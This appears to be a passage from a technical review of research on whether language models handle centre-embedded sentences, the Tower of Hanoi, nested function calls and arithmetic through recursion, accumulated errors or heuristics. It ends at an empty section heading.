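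Other failures had less to do with parsing. When the grammar implied that a teacher had read a mailman his rights, Gemini declined to name anyone. DeepSeek gave the right answer after 3,498 tokens and Claude after 601. Madhusudan and colleagues also report "overthinking" when models counted the entities in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The benchmark's answer is three, but the models answered four because they included the case. Four is a reasonable answer, so it isn't good evidence that the models failed to process the sentence's structure.

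### The earlier dispute over verb agreement

Before CenterBench, researchers argued about nested sentences using tests in which meaning offers little help. These tests rely on agreement, the rule that a singular subject takes a verb such as "holds" and a plural one takes "hold". The experimenter gives the model the beginning of a nested sentence and checks which verb form it assigns a higher probability.

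Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues first studied a recurrent network, the main type of language model before transformers, in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The network had learned a mechanism for agreement that worked with at most one level of nesting. They concluded that it did not process nested sentences recursively, although some of its errors resembled people's.

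Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested transformers, including versions of GPT-2, in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, illustrates their two conditions with these sentences:

- Short: "The keys that the man holds are for his car."
- Long: "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car."

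The transformers were almost perfect on the inner verb, "holds", in the short sentences. When three extra words came between "man" and "holds", their accuracy fell below chance.

Scoring below chance means the models systematically preferred the wrong form. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), found this only when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun, or to the majority of the nouns, would choose "hold" here. The short and long sentences have the same depth of nesting, so the result points to a cue-based error more than to a limit on depth.

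Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison with people had been unfair because the human participants had received instructions and practice, while the models had seen the test sentences with no preparation. Lampinen added a few example sentences to the prompts for two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. Lappin reports that the 7-billion-parameter version at least matched people after two examples, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on nearly all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples.

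The examples more likely showed the models what the task required than taught them a pattern they did not previously use, because two sentences are very little to learn grammar from. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that people may also need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences.

Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) extended the tests to sentences with up to four levels of embedding. According to Madhusudan and colleagues, GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels. But Hardt did not control for plausibility, so the meaning of the sentences may have helped GPT-4 answer correctly.

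Papers from 2026 mostly accept that large models handle agreement well but disagree about what this implies. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against "auxiliary oversight", or overlooking side factors that make a competent model fail. Lampinen makes this kind of objection. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. Lappin concludes that models outperform people on agreement but process language differently, citing Oh and Linzen's argument that models have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text.

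In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) proposes a stricter version of the agreement test. It would give a model a beginning such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised" and check whether "was" or "were" is the more likely continuation. The test would use the same sentence templates throughout, vary whether each noun is singular or plural, and include nesting depths absent from the model's training data. Boman has not yet published results, but this design would make it much easier to tell whether a model's choice of verb depends on the sentence's structure or on the nearest noun.

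### Comparison with human readers

People are also bad at these sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports that human readers correctly answered only 32.3% of questions about sentences with two embedded clauses, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored 98% on the same questions, even at their lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-4.1 scored 90% without reasoning.

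The comparison favoured the models. Participants saw each word for 0.4 seconds before it vanished and had five seconds to answer, whereas the models had the whole sentence in their input. The questions were also only about the deepest clause. A model could answer "Who did the student like?" from the phrase "the teacher that the student liked" and ignore the outer levels. The near-perfect scores therefore do not show that the models could recover the whole structure.

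Amouyal and colleagues tested 31 models on seven difficult sentence types, each with an easier version for comparison. For the nested type, the easier version was "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". Many small and medium-sized models did worse on the nested version, as people do, while the strongest models did about equally well on both. On other sentence types, some of the weakest models showed no difference because they did badly on both versions. The researchers conclude that models resemble people most when they are neither too weak nor too strong.

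Strong models can make more errors on sentences that invite a wrong first reading than on sentences with two levels of nesting. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the man is not necessarily hunting the deer, but readers tend to think he is. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four types of sentence like this and 93.7% on the other three types. It did considerably better with more reasoning.

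CenterBench also tested 24 human volunteers. They scored 83% on plausible sentences with one embedded clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. Plausibility helped them at two and four clauses but hurt them at three. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this uneven effect with the models' growing reliance on meaning, but the human test used only one sentence for each depth and condition. Each percentage comes from three people answering six questions, so it may reflect the particular sentence more than its depth.

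Linguists distinguish competence, which is knowledge of a rule, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. They therefore do not usually conclude that English speakers who fail on nested sentences lack the rule for embedding clauses. Ziv and colleagues explain that this distinction accounts for why sentences get gradually harder with each level of nesting, and why a pronoun in the innermost clause can make them easier. Psychologists have also found that people often settle for a "good enough" interpretation based partly on plausibility, and a person who uses that shortcut may still know the rule.

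Ziv and colleagues doubt that this defence works for language models, because they see no reason why more time or working memory would change how a model handles centre embedding. The CenterBench results are evidence against this view. Claude's accuracy on easy questions about the deepest implausible sentences more than doubled when it used reasoning, so its failures when answering directly do not prove that it lacked an accurate method.

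A model with room to write can handle these sentences correctly without recursion. It can list the nouns and verbs and pair them from opposite ends, the first noun with the last verb and so on, which gives the right answer at any depth. Perfect accuracy therefore would not show that the model used recursion, and the same is true of a person working with a pencil.

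## Tower of Hanoi and nested tool calls: wrong rule or accumulated errors

A model that writes out its work can take one small step at a time, but a long solution gives it many chances to make a mistake. In 2025, the Tower of Hanoi became the main example in a dispute about whether reasoning models fail on problems with long solutions because they follow a wrong rule or because small errors accumulate.

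### The puzzle and its recursive solution

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The recursive solution has three steps:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks from A to B by this same procedure.
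2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks from B to C by this same procedure.

The base case is a single disk, which the player moves directly. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. Each extra disk adds one level of nesting and roughly doubles the number of moves, so a fall in accuracy as disks are added could come from the deeper nesting or the longer solution.

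The puzzle also has an exact shortcut. It becomes visible when the moves have binary numbers, as here for three disks:

| Move | In binary | Disk | From and to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | smallest | A to C |
| 2 | 010 | middle | A to B |
| 3 | 011 | smallest | C to B |
| 4 | 100 | largest | A to C |
| 5 | 101 | smallest | B to A |
| 6 | 110 | middle | B to C |
| 7 | 111 | smallest | A to C |

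The position of the last 1 in the move number, written in binary, determines which disk moves. The smallest disk moves if that 1 is in the last place, the second smallest if it is one place further left, and so on. Each disk travels round the pegs in a fixed direction, with neighbouring sizes going opposite ways. A player can follow these rules without a stack and without considering any subproblem, so a correct list of moves is not evidence that the player used recursion.

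### The collapse in early reasoning models

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi to several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each number of disks and let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. An answer counted as correct if all its moves were legal and the disks ended up on the right peg, even if a shorter solution existed.

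Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero on larger puzzles. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder until about the point of collapse, then wrote less, although most were well below the output limit. All these models date from early 2025, so their collapse points are not the limits of current systems.

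In another test, the prompt included the recursive procedure as pseudocode, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a basic weakness in following logical steps, because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. The result is also evidence against a simple version of the wrong-rule account, since supplying the procedure should have helped if the models had failed because they didn't know it.

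Critics replied that the models had probably memorised this famous procedure already, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides, and again found no meaningful improvement. This is not surprising, because the pseudocode for that puzzle only describes how to try every legal move and back out of dead ends, not which move to make.

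### Output limits and random sampling

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) recounts an argument by other critics, Lawsen and colleagues, that the models had run out of output tokens. They assumed that each move takes about five tokens and that the model repeats the full list of moves at every step. Seven disks would then take 5 × 127², or about 81,000 tokens, which is already over the limit.

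Listing the moves once takes far fewer tokens. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of algorithmic problems, estimates 12 tokens per move, or 3,060 for eight disks and 12,276 for ten, excluding thinking. Twelve disks would take about 49,000 tokens and leave few for thinking. The prompt also told the models to write out the complete list for every solution they considered, so five attempts at ten disks would use nearly all of the limit.

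The objection may therefore apply to the largest puzzles, but it does not explain the collapse at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues point out in their reply that the first illegal move there typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Su and colleagues found the same kind of collapse with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and none of their models' answers were cut short.

Another suggestion was that random sampling caused the errors. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so in a long answer it will sometimes pick an unlikely one. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. It failed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

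Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. But the test does not rule out accumulated errors, because a model can also make mistakes when it computes the probabilities. The test is also coarse, because each number of disks has only one starting position. Without sampling, the model should give almost the same answer every time, so its accuracy at each size will be close to either 0% or 100%.

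### How small errors produce a sharp collapse

Suppose a model knows the right procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle is 0.999 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The accuracy per move is the same in every row, yet the success rate falls from 97% to 2%, so a sharp collapse does not require a wrong rule. A slightly less reliable model would collapse at fewer disks. DeepSeek-R1's 18% success rate at eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move, which would give a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, there is a more than 40% chance that 25 attempts would all fail.

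Accumulated errors also explain why the first mistake comes early. If 1% of moves go wrong, the first error comes around move 100 on average, whether the full solution has 1,023 moves or 4,095. An early mistake is good evidence against an output limit, but it does not show that the model has the wrong procedure.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) extend this idea in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They found that assuming independent errors fits real accuracy curves poorly, and they propose that errors accumulate and depend on one another. In their account, attention should focus on a few relevant tokens at each step but also picks up a little from irrelevant ones. These small contributions add up as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error exceeds a threshold.

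They treat the largest error in an answer as a vector with q random components, whose typical size grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The model succeeds if the vector stays below the threshold, which gives

accuracy(c) = P(z₁² + … + z_q² < q / (r · c²)),

where the z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number r measures how noisy the model is on the task, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both come from fitting the curve to data, and the full formula also allows values of q that are not whole numbers.

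For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)). The following comparison uses an invented noise level of r = 0.0001 and sets the rate of independent errors so that both accounts give 63% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulating errors keep accuracy near 100% for longer and then make it fall faster, so the graph looks even more like the sudden loss of an ability.

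### Relabelled disks

To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning switched on, for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a model could not copy a solution it had memorised. For example, the smallest disk might be labelled 0 and the next smallest 7. The prompt also supplied the binary rule for finding which disk to move.

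Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve. In the fits, it falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of disks was always ten and the binary rule needs no stack, so length alone can produce the collapse, without greater depth or a failure to handle recursion.

The formula also fitted most of the seven other tasks. One was a chain of calculations that multiplies each result by one number and adds another, like a deeply nested expression that can be evaluated with a running total. The fitted curves for that task reach 50% at roughly 50 steps for DeepSeek-R1, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

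A good fit supports the general shape of the curve more than it supports the proposed mechanism. The formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and Raju and Netrapalli did not look inside the models to check whether attention errors build up. A version with uncorrelated errors, which grow more slowly with length, fitted the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the correlated version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

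An experiment on multiplication gives more direct support. If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, a model should make fewer of them when the relevant tokens are easier to find. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number before multiplying. The fitted noise level fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash became more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also changed the procedure, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

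The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one method, its errors fitted the curve. A model can therefore both choose its rule unreliably and make errors in carrying out whichever rule it chooses.

### Observations that separate the two accounts

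The shortest solution for twelve disks starts by moving the ten smallest from A to C, so its first 1,023 moves are the entire ten-disk solution. A model with a fixed error rate should do equally well on these moves in both puzzles. But Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. With so few answers for each size, chance may explain some of the difference. If the difference is real, the larger puzzle made the model worse at moves it could otherwise get right, perhaps because it switched methods or put in less effort.

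Comparing different puzzles also shows that errors do not depend on length alone. A river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people takes only 11 moves to solve, yet models failed as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. A single error rate for all tasks cannot explain why a model manages a hundred moves of one puzzle and only three of another, so familiarity with the task must matter too.

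Familiarity may also have helped with the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the ordinary 255-move puzzles, but with shuffled labels its accuracy fell to about half after only 37 moves. Memorised move sequences could explain the difference, but so could the extra work of looking up each label and following an unusual rule. Shuffling the labels without changing the procedure would distinguish between these explanations.

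Another test is to show the model the current position and ask for one move. If it fails because it loses track of the disks, this should help. Su and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that made a single move and returned the new position. The models' performance collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often looped. At eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

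Loops are hard to explain as independent errors, because a model making random mistakes would not keep repeating them. But the experiment does not isolate the model's rule. The full history of moves stayed in its input, so the model may have been copying its own earlier moves. It also had to recover from legal but unhelpful moves, and neither the usual list of moves nor the binary rule gives the next move from an arbitrary position. Su and colleagues also ran each test only once. A cleaner experiment would show the model one position at a time, without the history, and record which positions it gets wrong. Errors from a wrong rule should recur on the same positions, while random errors should be spread more evenly.

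Su and colleagues also report that the models' choices moved further from random play as disks were added, which they interpret as increasingly rigid behaviour. Small samples could explain part of this trend. Eight disks can be in 3⁸ = 6,561 positions, so a model visits many of them at most once, and even a random player appears to have a fixed preference in a position it has visited once.

Letting a model run code makes it possible to test whether it knows the procedure separately from whether it can carry it out. A program of a few lines prints the solution for any number of disks, and Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write programs for tasks like these. A model that writes the program correctly can state the right rule, although it may use another one when it lists the moves itself. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to test how well models carry out the steps.

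Srivastava and colleagues found that removing tools lowered overall accuracy on BeyondBench, which includes the Tower of Hanoi, by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. These models date from 2025, and the averages cover many problems that are not nested, so they do not show how deeply nested a problem a current model can solve with or without code.

### Nested tool calls, one level at a time

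Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether models that fail on a nested problem can solve its individual levels. Their prompts list short functions of this kind:

```
def cup(x): return x + 1
def tree(x): return cup(x) + 3
def boat(x): return tree(x) + 2
```

A model might have to find the value of boat(5). The innermost function gives cup(5) = 6, so tree(5) is 9 and boat(5) is 11. The chains had up to 24 functions, and comment lines kept the prompt equally long at every depth. The models could write no more than eight tokens, so they had no room for a chain of thought.

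The study compared having the model answer the whole question in one call with making a separate call for each level. With separate calls, a program first prompts the model for cup(5), then replaces the definition of cup with the line "cup(5) = 6" and prompts it for tree(5) in a fresh prompt. The study scored only the last answer.

The test covered eleven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a single call, they scored 88% to 100% on one function but at most 52% on a chain of four. At depth 8, eight of the models, from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, scored 1% to 15% with a single call and 43% to 99% with one level per call. Mistral-Small-24B still answered 70% correctly at depth 24.

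The models may have reached their low scores at depth 8 without following the chain at all. Each function adds 1, 2 or 3, so a model that counted the functions and added 2 for each would be right about 17% of the time if the three numbers are equally common. No model scored higher than that in a single call.

The improvement shows that these eight models could apply the one-level rule, so lacking that rule did not cause their failures. Independent errors at the same rate don't explain the failures either, because eight levels in one call would then score the same as eight separate calls. The single pass must have another problem, such as too few layers for the additions or a shortcut that works only on short chains. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the models could write out every step, and accumulated errors are a plausible explanation.

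When the prompt also listed the chain in order, single-call accuracy changed by no more than 9 percentage points on average, so finding which function calls which was apparently not what the models found difficult.

Errors still accumulate across separate calls. A score of 43% over eight calls corresponds to about 90% accuracy per call, and a score of 99% corresponds to about 99.9%. For four models, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tried calls that each covered two or three levels, the most that each model could solve at least 80% of the time. With these larger calls, the models scored only 24% to 51% at depth 8. Splitting the chain completely worked better because many calls that are almost always right do better than a few that are each 80% reliable.

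The method barely helped the three OLMo-2 models. With one level per call, they scored 4% to 6% at depth 8, which is equivalent to about 70% accuracy per call, well below their accuracy on a chain of one function. After the first call, the task differs slightly from that chain because the model has to find the inner function's value on its own line and use it in the outer function. The OLMo-2 models may have had trouble with this substitution.

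For the eight models that improved, the program handled the rest of the recursion. It decided where to split the problem, stored the remaining levels and passed each answer on, much as a separate program did in Zhiyuan He's locate-and-replace loop and in Yang and colleagues' training on isolated subproblems. The experiment therefore shows that the models had one part of the recursive rule, but not whether they would organise the recursion correctly themselves.

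### The assumption behind the depth bound

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use these results to support a theoretical limit on nesting depth. They assume that a transformer with L layers can handle at most α · L levels in one pass, where α is a constant that depends on the task and the numerical precision, and that it does no better than guessing beyond that depth. If this assumption holds, deeper problems require more layers, and making the network wider does not help.

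The assumption rests on Hahn's theorem, but that theorem concerns input length, and Yao and colleagues' construction needs only two layers for any chosen nesting depth. The assumption is therefore much stronger than anything known about transformers in general.

Their experiment with small networks also gives it little support. They trained transformers with 2 to 12 layers to name the type of each closing bracket in strings that were 194 tokens long at every nesting depth. Networks trained to depth 2 could handle two levels at least half the time, those trained to depth 4 could handle four or five, those trained to depth 6 could handle six to nine, and those trained to depth 8 could handle nine to twelve. The number of layers made no systematic difference.

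In the 114 of 120 training runs in which the network type reliably learned its training depths, splitting deeper strings into pieces within the training range raised average success from at most 4% to at least 98.7%. Because the length was constant, this is good evidence that depth itself caused the failures and that the depth of the training examples limited the networks.

### Models that call themselves

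A model can also manage the recursion itself. In the Recursive Language Models framework, the model stores a long document as a variable in a programming environment, writes code to examine it, and calls a language model on smaller pieces. At a recursion depth of 1, those calls go to an ordinary model that answers directly. At a depth of 2, the called model gets its own programming environment and can make further calls.

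Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced part of the original study and added the deeper setting. The two models were DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a single phrase in a long text, and the other, called OOLONG, was to classify and count many entries:

| Task and model | Ordinary model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a phrase, DeepSeek | 100% | 85% | 70% |
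| Find a phrase, Kimi | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons and never raised it. Each figure comes from a single run on 20 examples, so a fall from 42.1% to 33.7% is a difference of fewer than two examples and could easily be chance. DeepSeek's score of 0% without recursion is misleading because, as Wang found, the model had located the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format.

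The increase in running time is clearer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a phrase by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In some runs, the models kept checking answers they had already found, and in others they returned program code instead of an answer. One deep run was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

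The results show how hard it can be for a model to decide when to make another call and when to stop. They do not measure how deep a problem these models can solve, because neither task is nested the way an expression or a chain of functions is. A recursive program uses a base case to determine when to stop, and in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment the outside program made both decisions. Wang's models had to decide for themselves, and Wang recommends building better stopping rules into the framework and training models specifically to work this way.

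## The bag-of-heuristics account compared with the shortcuts on recursive tasks

When an outside program splits a nested expression into levels, the model still has to compute each operation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how language models do this for problems such as 226 − 68. They concluded that a model adds up the effects of many simple rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". Researchers have since applied this account to other tasks, but whether it fits nested ones is a separate question.

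### The arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt was two numbers up to 300 with one of the four basic operators between them, followed by an equals sign. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass.

To find the circuit, they patched activity from another prompt, such as "21+17=", into one component at a time of a run on "226−68=", and measured how far the prediction moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, the circuit has three stages:

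1. The first feed-forward block adds numerical features to each operand, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20.
3. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network raise the scores of likely answers.

When they replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the correct answer kept about 96% of its usual score, on a scale where zero is the score with every component ablated. In the later feed-forward blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it.

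Nikankin and colleagues then compared each important neuron's activity across all pairs of operands with a list of patterns:

- a range, where an operand or the result lies between two values
- a remainder, such as an even operand
- a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place
- two identical operands
- for division only, a small set of unrelated results

Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% fitted at least one pattern. A neuron counted as fitting a pattern if at least 60% of the prompts on which it was most active matched that pattern. This threshold is hard to reach by chance for a narrow pattern, such as results from 150 to 180, but much easier for a broad one. For example, half of all operands are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would reach about 50% by chance.

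### How weak rules single out one answer

Suppose four rules are active for 226 − 68, and each gives one point to every answer that fits it. The range rule matches a neuron in Llama3-8B. The other three are invented, but they belong to the types in the list.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Last digit 8 | Tens digit 5 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
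| 155 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 458 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |

No other number below 1,000 gets four points. 158 would still score highest without the tens-digit rule or the remainder rule, but it would tie with 458 and 758 without the range rule, and with 152 and 155 without the last-digit rule. In the real model, the neurons raise scores by different amounts, and far more than four take part.

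The correct answer satisfies all four rules. They are weak only because many other candidates also satisfy each one, so a heuristic in this sense does not have to be wrong.

### Knockouts, failures and training

If the account is right, removing a heuristic should mainly harm the sums to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the matching sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other sums. Accuracy would not fall to zero because, as the worked example shows, other rules can often still identify the answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern, so removing them makes no difference on those sums.

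In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues used each sum's operands and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. This is their best evidence, because the neurons' heuristic labels alone predicted which neurons the model would need for a given sum. It does not show that the neurons act independently.

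Their analysis of wrong answers was less conclusive. They compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the wrong ones, but this difference doesn't identify a class of sums on which the model should fail.

To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At every stage, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. But Pythia is a poor model for this purpose because, even after training, it solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B.

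### Later work on arithmetic

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for a sum in symbols, in Python code and in a word problem, and found a shared set. When a model failed on the symbols but succeeded in another format, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none.

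However, the copied activity came from a run that had already produced the right answer. The result therefore shows that these neurons carry the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped substantially, so the labels may be fairly loose descriptions of what the neurons do.

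A rival account describes addition as one ordered procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. On the circle for last digits, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees. That position represents 4, the last digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the operands to the final position, middle feed-forward blocks build the representation of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

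The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to one position on the last-digit circle is active for every sum with that last digit, so it would also count as matching a digit pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. Even simple addition, then, may not be a bag of heuristics.

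### Comparing quantities

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, applied the account to questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. With logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2. The total is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

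They define a heuristic by the task instead of by what a neuron does. A simple comparison rule is a heuristic if it gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities, so "choose the larger number" is a heuristic but the full formula is not. This definition separates incorrect rules from correct ones, but it doesn't separate bags of heuristics from ordered procedures. By this standard, the whole natural-order rule for adding one to a binary number would be a heuristic, because it fails on 111.

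Sasaki and colleagues tested seven Qwen and Olmo models, which were accurate when the quantities differed greatly and much less accurate when they were close. To explain this, they fitted simple formulas to the models' preferences. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the full formula explained 69% of the variation in preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. Among close comparisons, the full formula explained 2% and the cues explained 76%. The model therefore seems to rely on the crude cues even when they conflict.

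The interventions by Sasaki and colleagues are weaker evidence for heuristics. Replacing the parts of the model's vectors that encode the difference in numbers and the difference in units steered the model's answers more effectively than replacing the parts that encode each quantity on a common scale. But the two exact differences add up to the correct formula, so a model could use them to compute the answer exactly. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out exact computation, and that a model may combine it with heuristics.

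### Matching fragments of earlier computations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that a model without a general procedure recognises pieces of a computation from training and strings them together. For example, the first step in working out 7 × 49 is to compute 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. The same step occurs in 7 × 19, so a model could have learned it there.

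"Faith and Fate" tested older OpenAI models on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. The study also trained GPT-3 on these tasks, including about 1.8 million multiplication problems. GPT-3 then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step.

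For each step a model wrote, Dziri and colleagues checked how often the same step, with everything leading up to it, occurred in the training data. The steps occurred there much more often when the model's final answer was right. This is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and some of it may come from the measure itself, because a step with a wrong result cannot match anything in error-free training data.

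Errors in the working also cast doubt on whether the models followed their own steps. Of the correct answers to multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from training, 82.3% had at least one error in the working.

A model that matches fragments applies them in order and should fail when a problem requires an unfamiliar one. In a bag of heuristics, the heuristics act together on a single answer, so the model should fail when their combined effect favours the wrong candidate. A model could also do both, by stringing together familiar steps and using a bag of heuristics within each.

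### Othello and chess

Researchers have also described a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello as a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite this as concurrent work, but argue that their own finding goes further because heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably, whereas no heuristic is likely to work for every arithmetic result.

That difference weakens Othello as an example of a shortcut. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The board is finite, so a network could have one detector for each arrangement that makes a move legal. If the network also tracked the pieces correctly, these detectors would identify every legal move without error.

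In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero's network internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is evidence against the idea that networks rely only on simple heuristics, though the network may still use heuristics to judge each position.

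### Four questions about each shortcut

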